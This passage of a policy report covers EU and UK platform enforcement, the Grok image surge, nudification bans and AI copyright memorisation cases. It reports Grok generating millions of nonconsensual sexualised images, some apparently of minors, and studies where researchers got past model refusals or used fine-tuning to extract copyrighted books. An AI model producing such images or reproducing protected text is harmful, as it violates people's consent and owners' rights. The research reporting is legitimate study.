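The department objects mainly to whom the Commission held responsible. The decision made Musk and his companies jointly liable and referred to the turnover of everything he ultimately controls. This could greatly affect the size of future fines. If a platform has a turnover of €3 billion, the 6% ceiling is €180 million. If its owner's other companies bring the total to €20 billion, the ceiling rises to €1.2 billion. The department says that companies with no connection to the platform should not count, and that regulators generally may not look behind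 a company to its shareholders. A ruling for X on this point could lower the maximum fines without changing platforms' duties.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens and that the Commission had plenty of evidence (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

### Whether companies behave differently

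By 6 November 2026 the European Commission's log listed 28 designated services. The Commission had opened formal proceedings against twelve of them and fined three.

| Company | Proceedings opened | Fine | Time taken | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | 24 months | Checkmarks, advertising archive, data for researchers |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million, May 2026 | 19 months | Poor assessment of the risk of illegal products |
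| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million, July 2026 | 28 months | Poor assessment and reduction of the same risk |

Some companies changed particular features quickly once the Commission began investigating them. On 22 April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days, which is hard to explain without the law, and made binding commitments in August. On the day the Commission fined X, it accepted commitments from TikTok about TikTok's advertising archive, so a company facing a similar complaint could settle without a fine.

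Platforms have done less well at assessing risk. When the European Commission fined Temu, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the company's assessment underestimated concrete risks and lacked solid evidence (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AliExpress made commitments in June 2025 on moderation, complaints, advertising and tracing sellers, but a year later the Commission still fined it for failing to identify and reduce the risk of illegal goods (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AliExpress called the decision disproportionate (Jahangir, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, 2026). The Commission had already reduced the fine because the law was new (Retail Insight Network, *EU fines AliExpress €550m*).

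Meta's case is closer to ordinary content moderation. On 3 December 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI-made images of public figures to promote investments. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of such advertisements and billions of impressions in the EU. Meta's first four annual risk assessments identified the danger, which remained "largely unchanged" throughout. Users who spotted the advertisements lacked adequate tools to report them.

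If the Commission is right, Meta completed the required paperwork for four years without fixing the problem it described. Meta can still contest the finding, and the Commission, as a party to the dispute, has an interest in showing that its cases are strong. The Commission also chooses which services to investigate, so its cases over-represent the ones that seemed worst. The absence of proceedings against YouTube or Amazon may mean that they comply or that the Commission has not yet looked closely.

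Outside evidence is harder to find. Platforms must send their reasons for removals to a public database, which lets researchers compare how often and why they remove material. But the platforms write the entries, and the database leaves out illegal posts they missed, so its totals are as hard to interpret as any other count of removals. A platform can also change those totals by choosing a different reason from the list. Researchers could learn more by sampling posts themselves, and X was fined for obstructing that kind of access.

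The evidence so far suggests that platforms will change a feature or open an archive when a regulator can identify that specific feature or archive and threaten a fine. There is much less evidence that the duty to assess risks has made platforms reduce those risks, and the first fines for failing to meet that duty date only from 2026.

### The charge of censorship

American officials say the DSA amounts to online censorship. The Commission answers that the Act does not define illegal content and that the EU forbids any general duty to monitor what users post. Both points are true, but the largest platforms must also reduce risks to "civic discourse and electoral processes", and legal posts can create such risks. Because fines can reach 6% of turnover, a company may push lawful political posts down the feed to be safe, much as critics expected German reviewers to delete posts when in doubt.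 Users would have difficulty proving this, though the Act requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict a post's visibility.

The fines so far don't support the charge. One concerned transparency, the other two concerned goods on shopping sites, and none was for refusing to take down a lawful opinion. The fines also make it hard to describe the law as a campaign against American firms, since two of the three companies are Chinese and together owe €750 million, while X owes €120 million. By Peers's count, nearly half the companies that run designated services are not American.

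The harder cases are still open. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in December 2024, twelve days after ordering it to preserve data related to Romania's elections. In January 2026 it began investigating X's recommendation software and its chatbot, Grok. A decision that TikTok should have shown Romanian voters less of some lawful political material would be a much harder test of the Commission's answer than a dispute over checkmarks.

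### ChatGPT

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot to come under the Act's stricter rules (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. It has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, including a risk assessment (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT had been public for less than four years when it was designated, whereas Facebook was nineteen years old when it was designated in 2023.

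## Grok and sexualised images of real people

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and also owns X. ChatGPT normally answers one person in private, but Grok also has an account on X that replies in public. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, reported that xAI merged its image-editing tools into X in December 2025. Any user could then ask Grok to change a stranger's photo, and the altered picture appeared on X for everyone to see. The same company was now making the pictures and hosting them.

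### Sixteen days

Grok's editing feature launched on 29 December, according to The Independent. Typical requests were as short as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. Indicator reported that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made material, counted roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute that day among the images it was monitoring, and called its estimate conservative.

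*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post. It posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

By 3 January, a post from the Grok account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes (Fatimah 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The post came from a chatbot's account, so it is weak evidence of what the company knew or planned. According to TechSpot, X's spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This platform rule punishes users after the picture exists, but xAI could also have blocked the request.

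On Monday 5 January the British regulator Ofcom contacted X and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting people in the UK (Ofcom, 2026). The next day, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history and did not mention the images. X replied to Ofcom by the deadline.

X then limited image generation through the Grok account to paying users, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues and on 9 January according to The Independent, a difference that time zones may explain. The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still undress people in images, and the web version of Grok still did it for free, according to a timeline by Futurism.

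Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Two days later X added further blocks and said it would no longer let anyone use the Grok account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then largely ignored requests to put people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. xAI promised a similar block in the separate Grok app, but only "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and the Washington Post found that American users could still make the images there. AFP reported on 22 January that several countries had banned Grok. Others, including France, India, Australia and Brazil, had begun investigations.

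X blocked the most obvious requests sixteen days after launching the feature. This was far faster than YouTube or Facebook had acted, but by then Grok had already posted millions of pictures.

### Three million or 1.8 million

Outsiders could count the images because the Grok account posted them in public. The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X had earlier sued over its research on hate speech. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. Using AI, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, of which 101 appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation, which scales these proportions up to all 4.6 million images. The result is about three million sexualised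 images, including an estimated 23,338 that appeared to show children.

Another random sample of the same size would probably have given a total within about 30,000 of three million. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on only 101 pictures. A second sample could easily have contained 82 or 122, so a plausible range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of a sexualised image matters much more. CCDH counted any image that showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. A picture of a woman in a bikini therefore counted even if she had agreed to it, as did a picture of someone who does not exist. The ages are judgements from appearance, and a 19-year-old can look 17. But the estimate leaves out images people made privately in the Grok app or on its website. Indicator reported that the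 Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images, had discovered people using the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

The New York Times counted only women, used a larger sample and reached a lower figure. Its reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images of women and the other judged whether those images were sexual. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women, or at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images.

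A third analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), appeared on 5 January.

| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women and children | 65% |
| New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

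In the AI Forensics sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing were women, so about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the New York Times's share. Two groups using different methods got nearly the same result, so 1.8 million seems a sound minimum for sexualised images of women, though it doesn't show whether the women consented. AI Forensics also reported that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times CCDH's share for children, but the AI Forensics figure includes 18-year-olds and images that were not sexual.

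For comparison, the forum Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest collections of fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Many of Grok's pictures were much milder than those videos, so the comparison is only of volume, not severity.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". That could be true even if CCDH's estimate is right, since its definition does not require nudity. He also suggested that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, but that does not explain what Grok produced in response to requests as plain as "put her in a bikini".

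### What X and xAI could have known

People inside both X and xAI had foreseen the problem. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, but had trouble working out which team at xAI to tell. xAI's own safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms such as help with cyberweapons, had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

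The public had some warning too, as a June 2025 post on X about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok had fulfilled about 90% of requests to undress someone since that spring. xAI had originally told staff labelling Grok's outputs to skip sexual material, so that the model would not learn to make it. It had reversed this by the summer, and in August it added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content.

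Much of this account comes from former employees, some anonymous, who may have had reasons to criticise the company. But the Washington Post also obtained internal documents, and neither Musk nor xAI answered its detailed questions.

X's existing tools were a poor defence because they relied mainly on lists of known child abuse images, which could not include a photo that Grok had altered seconds earlier. xAI controlled the model, so it had the better option of checking both the request and the finished picture before posting anything. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI already blocked prompts for nude pictures of real people, although users can get round those blocks.

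The yearly risk assessments under the Digital Services Act (DSA) should also have made X consider the danger in advance. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, read X's three annual reports and found that none mentioned Grok. In one report, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". The reports discussed child protection mostly in terms of checking users' ages, which does not protect a child whose photograph an adult has altered.

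Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so the reports should have covered it. X might answer that Grok is a separate service, but that is hard to argue for the Grok account on X, because its pictures appeared as posts on the platform.

Outside researchers might have helped, but Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X had blocked research into sexualised images on the platform by AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated systems. Marsh adds that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok.

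There was also a commercial reason to move slowly. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher in the first nineteen days of January than in the same period in December, and the app entered the top ten on Apple's chart. Some of the new users may have come out of curiosity, and xAI was promoting a new model at the time. Catching these pictures did not earn anyone money in the way that Content ID's matches do for record labels.

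### A gap in British law

Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February why it was investigating X but not xAI. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users encounter one another's material, search services, and services that publish pornography. The Act therefore does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

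Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot makes. If a chatbot creates a picture without searching the internet, the Act generally applies only if users can share the picture on the service or if the picture is pornographic. In the second case, the provider's duty is to keep children from seeing it.

Suppose a man asks the Grok account on X to undress a colleague in a photo. X has to assess the risk of such pictures, try to keep people from seeing them, and remove them quickly once it knows about them. If he instead makes the request in the Grok app and saves the result to his phone, Ofcom cannot investigate xAI for creating the picture unless it is pornographic and xAI failed to check his age. He would still be breaking the law, because since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in Britain to create such an image or ask for one.

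The same gap appeared in an earlier case, when Ofcom fined an AI nudification site, which makes fake nude pictures from ordinary photos, but for lacking robust age checks. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, can go further. In February it opened an investigation into X and xAI, which will examine whether Grok used people's personal data lawfully and whether xAI built in adequate safeguards.

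Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, a fault with no direct link to the Grok reports. X fixed it, and by 14 October Ofcom had set aside the duties on children's access to concentrate on illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

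### The Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two main questions. One is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including illegal images and harm to women. The other is whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before launching the features, as the DSA requires when a change has a critical impact on a platform's risks.

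The second question should be easier to answer, because X either sent a report or did not. It also concerns the period before millions of people had the tool, when an assessment would have been most useful.

The case was still open on 3 December 2026. The Commission issued its first three DSA fines 19 to 28 months after opening proceedings. At that pace, a fine over Grok would come between August 2027 and May 2028. Vergnolle calls the case a test of the whole Act, because child abuse images are more clearly illegal than almost any other material. She argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the law here, it will do worse with disinformation or addictive design. Ten months is too early to call the case a failure.

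### Removal within 48 hours

The United States took a different route with the Take It Down Act, which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing the law's platform rules on 19 May 2026. Platforms must give people a way to report intimate images shared without their consent, and must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026).

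The request resembles a copyright notice. It must include a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details, and a brief statement that the requester believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual. The Act sets a fixed deadline, whereas copyright law requires only "expeditious" removal. A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act. Ignoring 100 valid requests could cost $5.3 million.

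A removal deadline does little to slow a tool like Grok. If a stranger asks it on Monday morning to undress a woman in a holiday photo, the result appears almost at once. If a friend tells her about it on Tuesday evening and she sends a removal request immediately, X can leave the picture up until Thursday evening and still comply with the law. The stranger may meanwhile have made another picture from a different photo, which she has to find and report separately because it is not an identical copy. If he made it in the private app and sent it to his friends, she may never learn that it exists.

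During the surge, Grok produced about 190 sexualised images a minute, or more than 11,000 an hour, according to a CCDH estimate reported in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. At that rate, it could have made nearly 550,000 more in the 48 hours X would have to answer one request. By contrast, when X restricted Grok to paying users, the number of new images dropped without any victim having to file a request.

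Removal still matters to victims because it stops more people from seeing the picture, including an employer who searches for the woman's name a year later. The Act applies whichever tool made the picture, including open-weight models that nobody can recall, and it also covers real photos posted by a former partner. On 5 January, when one woman replied "Immediately delete this" to a sexualised picture of herself, platforms did not yet have to act within 48 hours, and she had no federal agency to complain to under the Act. Since May, platforms have had to meet that deadline, and victims have had an official complaint site.

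The Act also makes posting such images a crime, and federal prosecutors in New York have announced two arrests. On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen companies it did not name, but it made no formal finding against any of them. Orrick notes nobody yet knows how hard a platform must look for copies.

Even after a successful removal, a victim may have more to do. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites in late September for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. They found manipulated images still online for eight, all women. For another 22, they found pages with a link to an image-generating tool beside the member's biography or portrait. For 26 members, search results remained after authorities had seized the websites.

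Their headline figure of one in six women members may include politicians whose names were used only to attract search traffic. But the leftover search results are a problem, because a victim may have to ask the search engine separately to remove each link. Shultz and colleagues also point out that Britain now has a 48-hour rule like the American one, while the EU has no fixed deadline.

### A ban on the tools

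The EU has instead tried to stop people from getting the tools. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or showing them in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A second clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

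Köver explains that the ban also applies to general chatbots and image generators, unless they have adequate technical safeguards. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model counts as the provider of a new system and becomes liable for it. AlgorithmWatch had warned that holding developers liable for every misuse of an open model would harm research and help the largest companies, and this rule partly addresses that concern. The rule will be hard to enforce against someone who runs the altered model at home.

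The ban may also miss many of the pictures that caused the outcry. On a plain reading, a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini shows neither her intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity, yet CCDH counted such pictures among its three million. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

It is also unclear whether Grok has adequate safeguards. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok.com, and that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating publicly. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI by then, and it estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing.

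Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. She has a point about X, since the DSA already applied to it. But most nudification sites are small and often based outside the EU, so the DSA's strictest duties don't apply to them.

The EU's ban on AI nudification covers nudification sites, but nine of the ten leading sites were still available in the EU on the ban's first afternoon, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The only one that appeared to have gone offline was subject to Estonian law. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One afternoon is too short to judge a law, but operators had known about the ban since July and most had not complied voluntarily.

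National authorities do most of the enforcement, together with the Commission's AI Office. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that in the week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it.

On the same day, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, through which people find these tools, how they were keeping nudification apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission already supervises these companies and can fine them under the DSA even when it cannot find the person who runs a nudification site.

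## Copyrighted characters and memorised text in model outputs

On 30 September 2025, three months before X gave every user Grok's image editor, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos from written requests, and an app for sharing them. Within days people had made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants, Pikachu and Mario, including one of SpongeBob giving a speech as a dictator, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*.

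### From opt-out to opt-in

At launch, copyright owners who did not want their characters in Sora's videos had to opt out. The animation news site Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios advised their clients to do so, and that lawyers predicted lawsuits. Opting out was in one way less work for owners than YouTube's notice procedure had been for Viacom, since a single request could in principle cover every future video of a character. But copyright normally requires anyone who wants to use a work to get permission first, and OpenAI had reversed that.

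OpenAI changed course on 3 October, three days after the launch. In *Sora update #1*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners control over how people could use their characters, "including not at all". He compared this to the opt-in rule that Sora already applied to real people's faces. He also said OpenAI would try sharing revenue with owners who wanted users to generate their characters, and warned that some videos would get through that shouldn't.

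*After successful Sora PR, Sam Altman switches from opt-out to opt-in* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright lawsuits, speculates that OpenAI staged the whole episode for publicity. Altman did write that the company had discussed the question at length before launch, so the copyright owners' reaction can hardly have surprised it.

The rule for real people was stricter from the start. Sora was not supposed to show recognisable public figures without their consent, and users could decide who was allowed to make videos of them. This works for living people, who can say yes or no. But users also made outlandish videos of the dead, including Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers, and OpenAI restricted these only after family estates and an actors' union protested, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora*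 (2026).

In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI. The agreement was to run for three years, and Disney+ subscribers would have been able to watch a selection of the resulting videos, according to Laughing Place's *OpenAI to Shut Down Sora App, Bringing Disney Deal to an End*. Disney was also to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. The deal consisted of stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares, and included no cash licence fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Disney's return would therefore have depended more on OpenAI's share price than on how often people generated its characters.

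On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora. Its deal with Disney also ended, before any money had changed hands, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Sora had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January its downloads had fallen 45%. OpenAI also dropped plans to put Sora's videos into ChatGPT because it needed the computing power elsewhere, according to an internal memo described in The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*.

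OpenAI closed Sora less than six months after launching it, too soon to learn whether Altman's controls or revenue share would have worked. The closure also could not remove the videos that people had already downloaded and reposted. Civil society groups complained that people harmed by those videos still had no redress (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*).

### Why Content ID would miss SpongeBob

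Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* compared Sora to early YouTube and predicted that it would need the same "boring plumbing". But even if SpongeBob's owner gave YouTube every episode, Content ID would not match any of them to the video of SpongeBob as a dictator, because the video's pictures and soundtrack were new. Detecting it would take a classifier that recognises the character in any pose, costume or drawing style. Someone would then have to judge whether the video was too close to the original or a lawful parody.

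Courts are also slow to make that judgement. Outputs differ from the originals and from one another, so owners will probably have to litigate each alleged infringement separately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. A user may also change the picture before using it, and a lawyer quoted there doubts that an unfinished work can infringe.

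Memorised text is easier to deal with than copyrighted characters. If a chatbot prints a page of a novel, there is an original to compare it with, so something like fingerprint matching can work.

Style is a harder case than characters or memorised text, because copyright generally does not protect it. Anyone may write a new song in the style of a famous songwriter, and a model's imitation may copy none of her lines. In their *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) against Anthropic, music publishers argue that machine-written lyrics flood the market for human ones, and that this counts against Anthropic's defence that training was fair use. They cite the US Copyright Office and a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, in support. On this argument, a company could lose its fair use defence for training even if no single imitation infringed copyright.

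### How a model comes to hold a book

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. If it gives the correct token a probability of 90% at each step, it will reproduce a 200-token song lyric exactly about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99% it will succeed in about 13% of attempts, and at 99.9% in about 82%. Chatbots often favour the likeliest token, which raises these odds. A small rise in the probability of each correct token can therefore turn a model that almost never reproduces a lyric into one that usually does, which is close to having a stored copy.

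Lawyers disagree about when a model counts as containing a copy of a work. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) addresses this question and points out that a model that cannot reproduce a work exactly may still produce a near-verbatim version. American courts have long held that infringement does not require exact copying.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They tried to get the text of thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright, and measured how much of each book came back in long, nearly word-for-word passages in the right order. A run of fewer than 100 matching words did not count. Their best results for the first Harry Potter book were:

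| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the model refuse at first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

When a model refused, the researchers first had to get round its safeguards. Each figure comes from the best single run for that model, and the settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less. The models are more than a year old, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's own app by the end of November 2025. The researchers warned the four companies in September, and 90 days later the method still worked on some of the systems.

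The test shows what a determined person could get out of a model. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) studied a separate question, whether ordinary users receive copied text by accident, on three models with fully public training data. They collected 10,000 replies for each kind of prompt and searched for each reply in the training data. Between 14 and 52 replies in 10,000 were long passages that appeared there word for word when the prompt was the opening of a training document, compared with no more than 3 when it was an ordinary sentence.

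At a rate of three in 10,000, a service that answers 100 million requests a day would still copy text in 30,000 of its answers. But the prompts were not real user requests, and the models lacked the safeguards of a commercial chatbot. With no prompt, or only one common word, the models mostly copied about as much as in the targeted test, and what they copied was largely software licences, code and templates, which few people would sue over.

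The study is less relevant to song lyrics, because a user who types the title of a hit song and "lyrics" is making an ordinary request, not an attack. The user wants the exact text that the owner wants to license.

### What the controls can do

The surest way to stop a model reproducing a work is to leave it out of the training data. Ahmed and colleagues tested the four models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four had finished training, and none could continue it. Inclusion does not guarantee memorisation, since all four also failed on an older romance novel. Removing duplicates helps, because models tend to memorise text that appears repeatedly. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) lists deduplication, retraining and "unlearning" among the existing methods, and proposes a filter that can be added without altering the trained model.

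Copyrighted characters are much harder to keep out of training data than specific texts. A developer can delete every Spider-Man film and still have millions of fan drawings, toy photographs and reviews that show or describe what he looks like. Removing memorised material after training is also hard. In one of the models in Barmina's study, further training on mostly Danish text only modestly reduced long copied passages from the original English data.

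Developers can train a model to refuse requests for protected text, or they can block requests that name a protected work. GPT-4.1 refused to continue Harry Potter past the end of the first chapter, so refusals can limit how much a model reproduces. But extra training, known as fine-tuning, can undo them. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned frontier models to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced substantial parts of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, so their customers could cause this unintentionally.

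A filter that blocks characters' names cannot catch a prompt that contains none of them. According to *Disney and Universal sue Midjourney*, a summary of the studios' 2025 complaint against the image generator, the prompt "Superhero fight scene" produced a picture with Spider-Man in it. The studios picked that example, so it does not show how often this happens.

A company can also check a model's output before the user sees it. Searching for exact copies of text is feasible even on a very large scale, at least after the fact. To measure memorisation, Barmina and colleagues built a tool that traces large batches of finished replies back to the training data. Indexing about six trillion tokens took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time. In a trial on 360 passages, the tool found the text every time and the source document for 357. But it looks for exact wording, so it would often miss a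 copy in which the model had changed a word in every line. A match also would not show whether the text was in the public domain, or whether the user wanted a short quotation for a review.

Commercial filters let a great deal of text through in Ahmed's test. The researchers often asked for the next passage hundreds of times in one run without encountering any safeguard. A filter that compared the whole conversation with the book would presumably have detected the copying.

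The studios say Midjourney could use software to stop infringing pictures, and point to other products that recognise copyrighted works automatically. If those products match fingerprints of existing works, they would miss new drawings of the same characters, as Content ID would. A classifier for famous characters could do better, but it might also block parodies, which look very much like the originals.

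A platform that licenses material does not need to block it. Content ID got studios to tolerate infringing uploads this way, by letting them earn advertising revenue from the videos. Licensing is harder for generated video. When a label claims a wedding video that uses its song, YouTube knows which recording matched, whom to pay and what the advertisements earned. If a Sora video shows both Pikachu and Mario, somebody has to identify the two owners and decide how to divide the money. There may be little to divide, since Altman wrote that people were generating many videos for very small audiences, and each one used OpenAI's computing power.

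By 29 August 2026, however, one of the three record companies suing the music generator Suno had settled, as had two of the three suing its rival Uncharted Labs, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026), which counted 138 American copyright suits against AI companies. The court has postponed the next major ruling in the Suno case until 2027 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back*, 2026).

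### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely upheld its claims. ChatGPT had returned long parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests, according to *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing written on the day of the ruling.

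According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, as well as ruling on the outputs, the court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. It relied on the probabilities of the lyrics' tokens, which were often close to 100%.

OpenAI argued that an exception for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of large collections, covered what it had done. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the court disagreed because mining extracts information from a text, whereas here the model retained the text itself.

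The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop both reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, while acknowledging that a developer cannot easily remove data from a trained model. If a higher court agrees, an output filter will not be enough in Germany, because a model that stores the lyrics would infringe even if it never output them. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* predicts that compliance will require a mixture of filters, licences and retraining for later versions.

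The ruling covers nine songs and is not final. OpenAI filed its appeal in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. It could go on to the EU's Court of Justice, where a Hungarian case already raised some of the same questions, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

### Midjourney and the missing prompts

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and the court has joined a parallel case from Warner Bros. to theirs. The studios say Midjourney infringed their copyrights by copying their characters in training and by giving subscribers images of those characters.

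The studios' dispute with Midjourney has so far been mostly about evidence. Midjourney asked to see the studios' own prompts, including those that had not produced an infringing picture. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a judge's ruling on 15 June 2026 that the studios need not hand over the unsuccessful ones. This limits what the case can show about Midjourney's safeguards, because the infringing pictures alone don't show how often the model produces them. If the studios got 50 pictures of their characters from 60 prompts, the model produces them almost on demand, but if they needed 5,000 prompts, it does so 1% of the time.

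In July Midjourney asked the court to throw out the claims that it is liable for what its users do, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). It relied on the argument that had just won Cox its Supreme Court case, that a service is not liable merely because some customers misuse it. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios replied that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. Their allegation that Midjourney displayed infringing pictures in parts of its website that it curated itself gives them some basis for such a claim.

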